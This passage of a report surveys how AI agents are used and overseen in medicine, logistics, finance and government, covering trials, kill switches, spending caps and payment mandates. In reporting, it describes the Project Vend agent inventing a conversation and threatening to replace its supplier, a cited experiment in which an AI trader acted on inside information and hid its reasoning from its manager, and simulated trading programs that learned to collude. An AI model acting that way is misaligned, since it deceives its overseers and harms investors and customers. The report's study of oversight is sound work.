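AMIE has since been tested with real patients, under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 people by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. It was allowed to tell them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and had to stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed because of the AI, or asked to end it, or if the physician saw potential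 for clinical harm.

The supervisors stopped none of the conversations but spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. For 90% of patients, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one doctors reached in the following eight weeks, and for 56% that diagnosis was at the top. Raters who did not know the source of each treatment plan found AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinic's, but less practical and less cost-effective.

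Finding no stops in only 100 conversations is still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. The trial had no comparison group, and live supervision took more physician time than the usual appointment alone. That was reasonable for a first trial but would defeat the purpose of the system in everyday use.

A larger trial had no live supervisor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 adults in the United States either a basic chatbot or one of two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's visit. Clinicians who read the conversations found the agents more comprehensive than the chatbot and about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to say they felt prepared, but they answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers cannot show whether the visit went better.

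Utah has approved pilots in which an AI recommends a new treatment. In one pilot, Nolla Health's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe certain creams and gels. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. The company can apply for lighter review once doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has caught every case in which it must stop, such as pregnancy.

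### Why medical decisions are hard to oversee

A wrong renewal may do no visible harm for a long time. Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes and her kidneys have weakened since her last blood test, which can make the drug unsafe. She feels well and answers every question truthfully, so the AI renews the prescription for 90 days. If a doctor reviews the case a month later, she will already have taken the drug for a month. If nobody reviews it, her doctor may not discover the problem until her next blood test, and may not connect it with the renewal even then. In Utah's acne pilot, a severe adverse event returns the system to full human review, but only if someone notices the event and links it to the AI.

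Sampling is also likely to miss rare errors. If the AI approves 1,000 renewals in a month and five are wrong, a 5% sample has about a 23% chance of containing at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 41%. If the sample does contain an error, the reviewer still has to recognise it from a record the AI compiled.

Patients also differ in ways that a trial can miss. The Boston study excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, and its participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Two people had to leave the study during their conversations because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given for the appointment. A doctor in the room might learn this from a passing remark, but an agent that renews prescriptions has a set list of topics to cover.

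Finally, clinicians have little time to check an agent's work. In the Boston study, doctors received AMIE's transcript and summary before each appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported that they had no chance to read either. When a trainee saw the patient, only the trainee received the transcript, even though a senior doctor had to oversee the final plan. Doctors who leave history taking to an agent may also lose some of the skill they need to review it. In Utah, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, which raises questions about legal responsibility once renewals start going out before any physician has read them.

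## AI agents in logistics

Software made many decisions about moving and storing goods long before language models existed. A parcel company's routing program, for example, takes the addresses, vans and delivery times and searches for the cheapest set of routes that fits them all. In this method, called optimisation, people express the goal and the limits as formulas, and the program looks for the best solution. It can handle thousands of stops, but it can't read an e-mail from a haulier whose lorry has broken down. A language-model agent can read and answer that e-mail. Both kinds of software can count as agents, since IMDA notes that some agents run on fixed rules or on other kinds of neural network.

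| Decision | Software that typically makes it | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Van routes | Optimisation | Easy until the van leaves |
| Stock orders | Forecasting formulas and optimisation; language models mostly in trials | Possible until the supplier ships, costly afterwards |
| Freight quotes and bookings | Pricing software for the figures, language models for the messages | Usually possible, sometimes for a fee |
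| Supplier negotiation | Language models, within set price limits | Easy until someone signs |
| Warehouse robot fleets | Optimisation to assign jobs and keep robots apart | Easy for a wrong job, impossible for an injury |
| Driverless trucks | Specialised driving software | Impossible after a collision |

An AI agent can also use a routing program as one of its tools. If the furniture shop's agent did this but misread the delivery date, the program would find the best route for the wrong day.

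### Stock orders in a simulated supply chain

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could order stock for a whole supply chain. It used the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much beer to order from the next stage up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks. Each firm pays to store unsold beer and pays a penalty for orders it can't fill on time. The aim is to minimize the four firms' total cost.

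Small errors grow quickly in this game. Suppose customers buy four cases a week, and every firm keeps one week's supply in stock. One week the retailer's agent orders eight cases by mistake. The wholesaler's agent treats this as a doubling of demand and orders 12 cases, eight to replace what it ships and four to raise its stock to match the new rate. Likewise, the distributor orders 20 and the factory starts making 36. The retailer's error of four cases has led the factory to make 32 too many. By the time the beer arrives, the retailer has cut its orders back. The firms above it are now overstocked and order little or nothing, which starts a swing in the other direction.

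Economists call this growth of swings up the chain the bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues add a version for agents, which compares repeated runs of the same game:

Ψ = Var(a firm's orders in a given week) / Var(orders that week by the firm one step closer to the customer)

The variance is taken across runs, so a Ψ above 1 means that the agents' inconsistency grows from one firm to the next. To check that customer demand was not the cause, the researchers held it at four cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, most strongly far up the supply chain and late in the game.

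The main test used the game's standard demand, which jumps from four cases to eight and stays there. Each set-up ran for 30 games of 25 weeks each.

| Agents' model | Average total cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
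| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the whole chain's costs | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The benchmark was more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams under the same conditions. On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% below the students' and Qwen's were 77% below, and further tuning brought the best set-up to 80% below. The 33% and 77% figures imply slightly different student averages, of about 5,900 and 6,900. Using either average, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team's, while Qwen's worst run cost far less. The comparison with students doesn't show whether the agents beat an ordering formula, which a company that already uses one would need to know.

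Asking the model for the same decision 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the agents more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem is how the models reason about stock. For instance, they overreact to backlogs and overlook beer that is already on its way. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand cut costs for all the models tested, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility made the more advanced models do worse than with the current figure alone.

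Capping the agents' spending at twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst-case cost by 45%, without any training. The 22% may overstate the benefit, because the paper also reports a budget limit that saved this model only 3%. A cap is also easier to set in a game with known demand. A real company has to estimate demand, and a cap that is too tight would block a sensible large order during a surge.

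Training the agents on the whole chain's costs worked best, but it requires all four firms to share their cost data. Independent companies often have only their own cost data, and training each agent only on its own firm's costs made the chain perform worse than no training.

People cause the bullwhip effect too. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found it in teams of language-model agents, but the agents' orders varied much less than people's had in earlier experiments. The inconsistency that Long and colleagues measured is therefore a reason to limit agents' orders, but not evidence that people would order more steadily.

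### A shop run by an agent

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a language-model agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

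Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and its biggest loss came from buying a large number of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

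On 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what triggered the episode.

Some of the shop's limits were only written instructions to the agent. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes instructions that put the inventory at about 30 of each product and asked the agent not to order far more. A model can misread or ignore such instructions, whereas a cap in the ordering software, like the one in the Beer Game, applies whatever the model concludes.

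Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it tools to see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Claudius had no access to a payment page, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic also required it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting on new requests. Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this procedure among the changes that helped most. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and the staff had begun to tire of haggling.

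One new control was a second agent, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the second agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripling refunds and doubling store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. The company suspects that the shop made money despite the second agent.

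Both agents also missed legal problems. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, and the agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The check on purchases might not have caught this, because payment would not have been due until January. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

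All these customers worked for the company that ran the experiment. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, people there quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Andon Labs has since given another agent, Luna, a full-size shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, a budget of $100,000, two human employees and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one of Luna's early mistakes, though a shop can sell spare candles at a discount and absorb the loss.

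### Driverless trucks

Mistakes on a motorway are far harder to put right. Aurora, an American company, has run driverless heavy freight trucks on public roads since May 2025. Its system, the Aurora Driver, is specialised self-driving software, not a language-model agent. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the company had ten driverless routes across the southern United States by July 2026.

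Aurora's software makes every driving decision on its trucks, but only on routes and in conditions that the company has validated. The company validates each direction of a road separately, and night driving also needed its own validation. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the company opened the 600-mile route from Fort Worth west to El Paso in October 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reports that it was still completing validation of the return trip at that point.

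Aurora bases these decisions on a safety case, a structured argument backed by engineering analysis, simulations, track tests and road data. Edge Case, an engineering firm, reviewed it for three months and found it well structured and in line with industry practice. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the reviewers examined only a sample of the evidence, and that Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora says he had no part in the review. The review also did not measure how often Aurora's trucks crash.

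Driverless trucks still have a short road record. In October 2025 Aurora, which then had only five trucks operating, reported 100,000 driverless miles with no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver. The count is the company's own and leaves out any crash it blames on someone else. Even if the count is right, a system that caused one collision every 33,000 miles on average would have about a one in twenty chance of causing none in 100,000 miles. The total had reached nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June 2026, but fatal truck crashes are much rarer than one in 440,000 miles, so this distance is too short to show whether driverless trucks cause fewer of them.

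Aurora's driverless trucks have sometimes carried people. After the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat of Paccar's trucks. Aurora said the observer only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns. Aurora's second-generation trucks, launched in mid-2026 and built by another manufacturer, run without an observer in the driver's seat. A member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the back, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises.

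Evidence should build up faster as Aurora's fleet grows. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* reports that the company expects about 200 trucks late in 2026 and 1,000 by the end of 2027. At 100,000 miles a year each, 1,000 trucks would cover 440,000 miles in under two days. A rare fault in the shared software would also show up sooner, and on many trucks at once. In late October, management said that quality checks and late parts had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

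### Stopping when nobody answers

Requiring a person's approval can work for an agent that books freight, but not for decisions an agent makes while driving a truck. If a remote employee took ten seconds to reply, a truck travelling at 65 miles an hour would cover about 290 metres in that time.

Remote staff can still help autonomous vehicles with problems that don't need an immediate response. SAE, the engineering society, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, for example that it may go round a stationary lorry, and the vehicle steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data connection, which can lag or fail.

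A driverless truck has to be able to stop safely by itself, because its remote connection may fail just when it needs help. SAE calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. When the driving system detects a fault or conditions it can't handle, it slows down and tries to pull in somewhere out of traffic, such as the hard shoulder. If it can't get that far, it may have to stop in its lane, where other vehicles could hit it. Stopping safely requires steering, brakes, sensors and power, and one of these may have just failed, so driverless vehicles need backups. Roush, a partner company, installs them on Aurora's new trucks. Switching off the driving software at full speed would leave a loaded truck with nobody steering it, while switching off a purchasing agent halfway through a job usually leaves a few unfinished orders at worst.

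A human safety monitor is not a reliable substitute for a vehicle that can stop safely on its own. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, describes 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas involving robotaxis driving themselves under human supervision. The reports mention the safety monitor trying to intervene in only one of them. Some of the crashes happened when other drivers turned into the taxis, which a monitor may have had no chance to prevent. In others, the taxis hit stationary objects. One hit the door of a parked truck and caused a minor injury.

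## AI agents in finance

Financial firms mostly use AI agents to prepare decisions that people then make. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England surveyed firms with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that of the 105 firms that fully completed the survey, 80% had deployed agents but only 2%, about two firms, had given an agent broad autonomy. Firms use agents for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

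Surveys in Hong Kong found fewer firms using agents than in Britain. The city's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups, and 30% of respondents used agents while 25% were piloting them, mostly to retrieve data, draft documents, write software and run office processes, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. In a separate survey by a Hong Kong research centre, 13% of institutions had adopted agents and another 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The surveys covered different kinds of firms, which may explain the gap with Britain.

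Hong Kong firms that are prioritizing agents want them first for back-office work, customer checks and detecting money laundering. Over 70% are also interested in using them to monitor transactions and detect fraud. An agent can collect the records behind a suspicious payment and draft a summary, while an investigator still decides whether to block the account.

Trading firms are more cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). In another survey, 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde cited that figure in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. JPMorgan has discussed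 plans for agents that run for hours, but its chief analytics officer said longer-running agents were not yet secure enough for corporate use, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

### Checking where a client's money came from

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to help establish how wealthy clients made their money. Staff previously read each client's documents and wrote a "source of wealth" memo themselves. According to IMDA, the agents now read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and draft the memo following the bank's guidelines.

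Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking, and starts only when a set workflow triggers it. No agent can accept a client or make a credit or risk decision. People review the work after the agents assess the financial documents, and again before anyone relies on the memo.

The early review is valuable because a polished memo can hide a mistake in the figures. Suppose an agent reads a company's total dividend of $4 million as the client's own share, which was $400,000. The memo would then attribute $3.6 million of the client's wealth to dividends the client never received. A reviewer can easily catch this by comparing the extracted figure with the dividend statement, but someone who sees only the finished memo would first have to suspect an error. IMDA gives no error rates for the system, so the case illustrates a sensible design but not how well it works.

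### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Banks are cautious about agents, but they have long used conventional trading software that sends orders without anyone approving each one. On 1 August 2012, such software nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but the case shows how much damage fast automation can do when nobody has an effective way to stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events, following an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

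Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Its code still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to track when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so any order with that setting would trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

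From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then kept sending orders because it had no working counter to stop it. Senior staff saw a large position growing but could not quickly find its source. While the router kept trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

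In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion, which it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* recounts that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a competitor, Getco.

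Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit was not connected to any software that could block orders. The screen that staff used to monitor risk did not display it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost at once.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

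### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

The US SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

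A kill switch cuts a system off from the market after something has gone wrong. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for having no procedure to halt its order router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it. Software can also do this without a person, by comparing the number of orders leaving a router with the incoming customer orders and disconnecting the router when the two diverge.

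Pre-trade limits suit AI agents well because they apply to the order and not the reasoning behind it, so an agent cannot get an oversized trade through by arguing for it convincingly. An agent that splits a large order into small ones would still reach the firm's total exposure limit, as long as the firm counts all its orders together.

But an agent can follow a bad plan without breaking any limit. Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model, playing a trader, acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. An order based on inside information can have a normal size and price, so to detect the problem, a firm would need to know what information the agent had seen before it traded.

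A kill switch, which halts an agent's trading, can leave a firm exposed to losses if it is used partway through a plan. Suppose an agent buys £10 million of shares and is then due to sell futures contracts to offset any loss if the market falls. If someone stops the agent between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection. The switch therefore has to cancel outstanding orders and alert a person who can take over the remaining positions. If many firms stopped their agents in a falling market, fewer buyers would remain and prices could fall further.

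The Bank of England has explored kill switches for trading, Computer Weekly reported in July (*Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). By the end of September, its governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

### How a customer authorises an agent to pay

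Online payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy". When an agent makes the purchase, the shop and the bank need other evidence that the customer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment.

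Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes in size 40 when the price drops to £90 or less. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which contain her limits but no particular shop's offer. They also include the agent's public key, a code that lets others verify the agent's signature, so no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends that the mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

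The customer then reads and signs the mandates on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app. This screen must run on ordinary code without a language model, because a model could misdescribe what she is signing.

A week later the agent finds the shoes for £85. The shop sends it a signed description of the order, and the agent prepares two "closed" mandates for that exact order. Each contains a hash of the shop's description, a short code that would change if anyone altered the price or the shoes. The agent signs the closed mandates and presents them for three checks, together with the open mandates the customer signed.

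| Who checks | What they verify |
|---|---|
| The provider of the customer's payment details and, where relevant, the card network | The payment is within the limits she signed |
| The shop | The order matches the one it offered and is within her limits |
| The shop's payment processor | The payment details it receives are valid for this order |

All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the shop uses an agent to talk to customers. If the shoes cost £95, the purchase fails whatever the two agents have said to each other. If a purchase succeeds, the parties issue signed receipts, which they can use with the mandates as evidence in a dispute. When the customer is present, the process is simpler because she can approve the final order herself.

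The checks cannot show that the limits were what the customer wanted. If her agent wrote size 42 and she signed without noticing, every check would pass. AP2 also lets trusted agent providers sign open mandates in place of the customer. The shop then relies on the provider to have obtained her consent.

Another weak point in AP2 is the reuse of open mandates. An agent may not use one for a second order unless the first was rejected, which is meant to prevent it from buying the same item twice. But the agent is responsible for following this rule, even though the protocol otherwise treats it as a potential attacker. A shop cannot see what the agent has bought elsewhere, so the payment provider would be better placed to notice a second attempt.

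### Trading programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs can also harm other investors even when each one stays within its limits. 凤凰网 reports that in a simulation by Wharton School researchers, programs that never communicated could gradually arrive at manipulated prices by reacting to each other's trades. Lagarde has cited similar research on simulated markets.

Suppose two programs trade the same share, and each earns £10 a day if both trade cautiously. If one trades aggressively, it earns £15 that day, but the other does the same from the next day, and each then earns £6 a day. After three days the aggressive program has made £27, when caution would have earned it £30. A program that learns by trial and error to increase its profit can therefore settle on caution, even though nobody told it to cooperate. Other investors get worse prices as a result.

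Trading programs that stop competing with each other are difficult to supervise because a person who approved each trade would see nothing wrong. A firm may not know that its own program has stopped competing, since it cannot see the other program's strategy. Market regulators are better placed to supervise them because they can compare trades across firms. However, the evidence for this behavior so far comes from simulations. Real markets have more traders, who come and go, and that should make it harder for programs to settle into this pattern.

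### Many traders using the same few models

Agents built on the same model might also make the same mistake at the same time. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). If these models interpret news the same way, many firms may sell at once, and the falling price may prompt more sales.

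Basic statistics shows why this matters. Suppose n agents estimate a share's value, each with a typical error of σ, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

When 100 agents make unrelated errors (ρ = 0), most of the errors cancel out, and the average is typically off by 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single agent's error. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 0.71σ, and adding more agents barely reduces the error.

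Nobody yet knows how large ρ would be in a real market. In the Beer Game experiments, agents on the same model placed different orders in identical situations, which suggests that a shared model does not guarantee identical behaviour. Firms also give their agents different data and instructions. But the Beer Game agents also had common weaknesses, such as overreacting to backlogs, and a common weakness would push many traders in the same direction.

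Agents could also speed up bank runs. Barr warned that they may move deposits faster than banks can respond. If thousands of customers had told their agents to keep their savings safe, one rumour could set off withdrawals while the bank's staff and most of its customers were asleep.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a more immediate risk, because it exists even when agents have no autonomy. In the British survey, the three largest AI model suppliers accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported with such suppliers. Lagarde described how a US export-control directive in June led one provider to suspend access to two advanced models, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. Access to one model returned within weeks, but the other remained limited to organisations that the US government had vetted.

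### What supervisors ask of firms

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that proposed 12 non-binding practices for using AI. The draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A threshold for single transactions is easy to apply, but it needs a limit on the total as well. Otherwise, an agent could make ten payments of £900 without approval under a £1,000 threshold.

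In the final version, published in October, the FSB asks firms to define when an agent must seek approval, based on the risks of each use. Oversight should also reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector* reports that the FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". Dropping the advice was sensible because controls on employees rely partly on the fear of dismissal, which has no obvious equivalent in software.

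Hong Kong's securities regulator likewise wants controls that match an agent's powers and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every action. This is more realistic for trading, where waiting for a person to approve each order would remove most of the benefit of speed. It also means firms must rely on limits and automatic stops that work without a person.

British authorities mostly intend to apply existing law. The FCA told Parliament in October that it was not asking for new powers over AI for now, according to Legal 500. Six days later, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, confirmed in a speech that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. That could help firms learn from warnings at other firms, like Knight's $7.5 million one. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of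 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, compared agents to people who act on someone else's behalf and may pursue different aims. He stressed governance and accountability but did not call for new regulation. The committee warned that month that agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings and shortages of cash, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports.

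The FCA also plans to use agents in its own work. One will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI*. The FCA hopes the agent will detect market abuse faster and free its staff for more complex cases. The FCA will have to decide how many of the agent's warnings a person should check, and how to find cases the agent misses.

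## AI agents in public administration

Most of the agents that governments use today renew licences, take payments or help officials with paperwork. Some governments plan to go much further, most of all the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. It will assess ministers partly on how fast they make the change. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs have each set a target of 75%, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

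Targets like these reward quick conversions, and a minister assessed on speed has a reason to cut testing short. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes how Dubai's electricity and water authority made 16 of its 21 services "autonomous" in under 90 days. But 13 of the 16 rely on the same framework for reconciling payments, so the count is a poor measure of how much the software decides in each service.

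The federal government launched its first four agents in May, and they mostly assist staff. One supports purchasing teams, one checks data for tax audits, one finds information for employees who deal with the public, and one manages IT services, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026). The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI only in November, together with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents.

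Agents for the public, which several of the emirates run themselves, have wider powers.

| Service | What the system does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TAMM AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | Renews certain licences and medical appointments before they lapse, without a new request | In use |
| Trade licences, Ajman | Alerts the holder, arranges renewal of the tenancy contract if necessary, then renews the licence | First renewal completed by July 2026 |
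| OneClick, Ajman Free Zones | Takes an investor from a business idea through identity checks, signature and payment to a licence | Launched in 2026 |
| Mahboub, Dubai | Pays a driver's fines and then renews the vehicle's registration in the same conversation | New version developed |
| Mira, federal government | Lets people ask for services in their own words | Due in March 2027 |

Under national guidance from August, designers should obtain the customer's consent before an agent acts and tell the customer afterwards what it did. WAM also mentions human oversight "where required", but does not specify which decisions require it. TAMM processes 95% of its requests "using AI", which could mean anything from reading a document to deciding the case. WAM gives no figures for errors, refusals or complaints.

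### Answers and actions in Britain

Britain began with GOV.UK Chat, a tool that answers questions from published guidance but cannot take actions. It has been available in the government's app since May 2026. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports the results of two pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked a total of about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the tool now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer. Assessors marked down answers that covered only part of the question, and many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete in this way.

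The tool also withstood all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, but the survey analysis covered only 45 responses.

Readers can check an answer that links to the official page, so ninety per cent accuracy may be good enough, but an agent that misread the same guidance could submit the wrong form. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, from August 2025, describes a plan for agents that would complete applications and book appointments. For someone moving house, they might change the address on a digital driving licence, register the person with a new doctor and update their voter registration. Use would be optional, and a national rollout could begin in late 2027.

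The first version, which Anthropic is helping to build, is a more limited assistant that gives jobseekers career advice, helps them find training and directs them to the right service. It stores information from earlier conversations, and users control what it keeps. Anthropic does not describe it as submitting applications or changing official records. In January 2026 the UK government expected the pilot to begin later that year.

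In another British project, government engineers will work in the Liverpool region from January 2027 on tools that could identify 16- to 24-year-olds who need help finding work or training. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) promises that trained professionals "will always make the decisions" about a young person's support. That promise covers the help an adviser offers, but an adviser may never learn of a young person whom the tool fails to identify.

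### Officials who build their own agents

In October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began introducing an agent tool on Gennai, the government's shared AI platform, which it intends for about 180,000 officials. Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) reports that officials can have an agent gather information, organise it and write a document. A more powerful tool, planned for around December, can work through tens or hundreds of steps, editing files and running commands. The rollout is still a trial, and the government will consider full use from the 2027 financial year, after checking costs and performance.

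Officials can also write down a procedure as a "skill", which includes the criteria for judging a case, the documents to consult and how to treat exceptions. Other ministries can then download it. This could preserve knowledge that offices now lose when experienced staff retire or move. It could also spread mistakes. If an official writes the wrong income limit into a skill, every office that reuses it will apply that limit until somebody checks it against the law.

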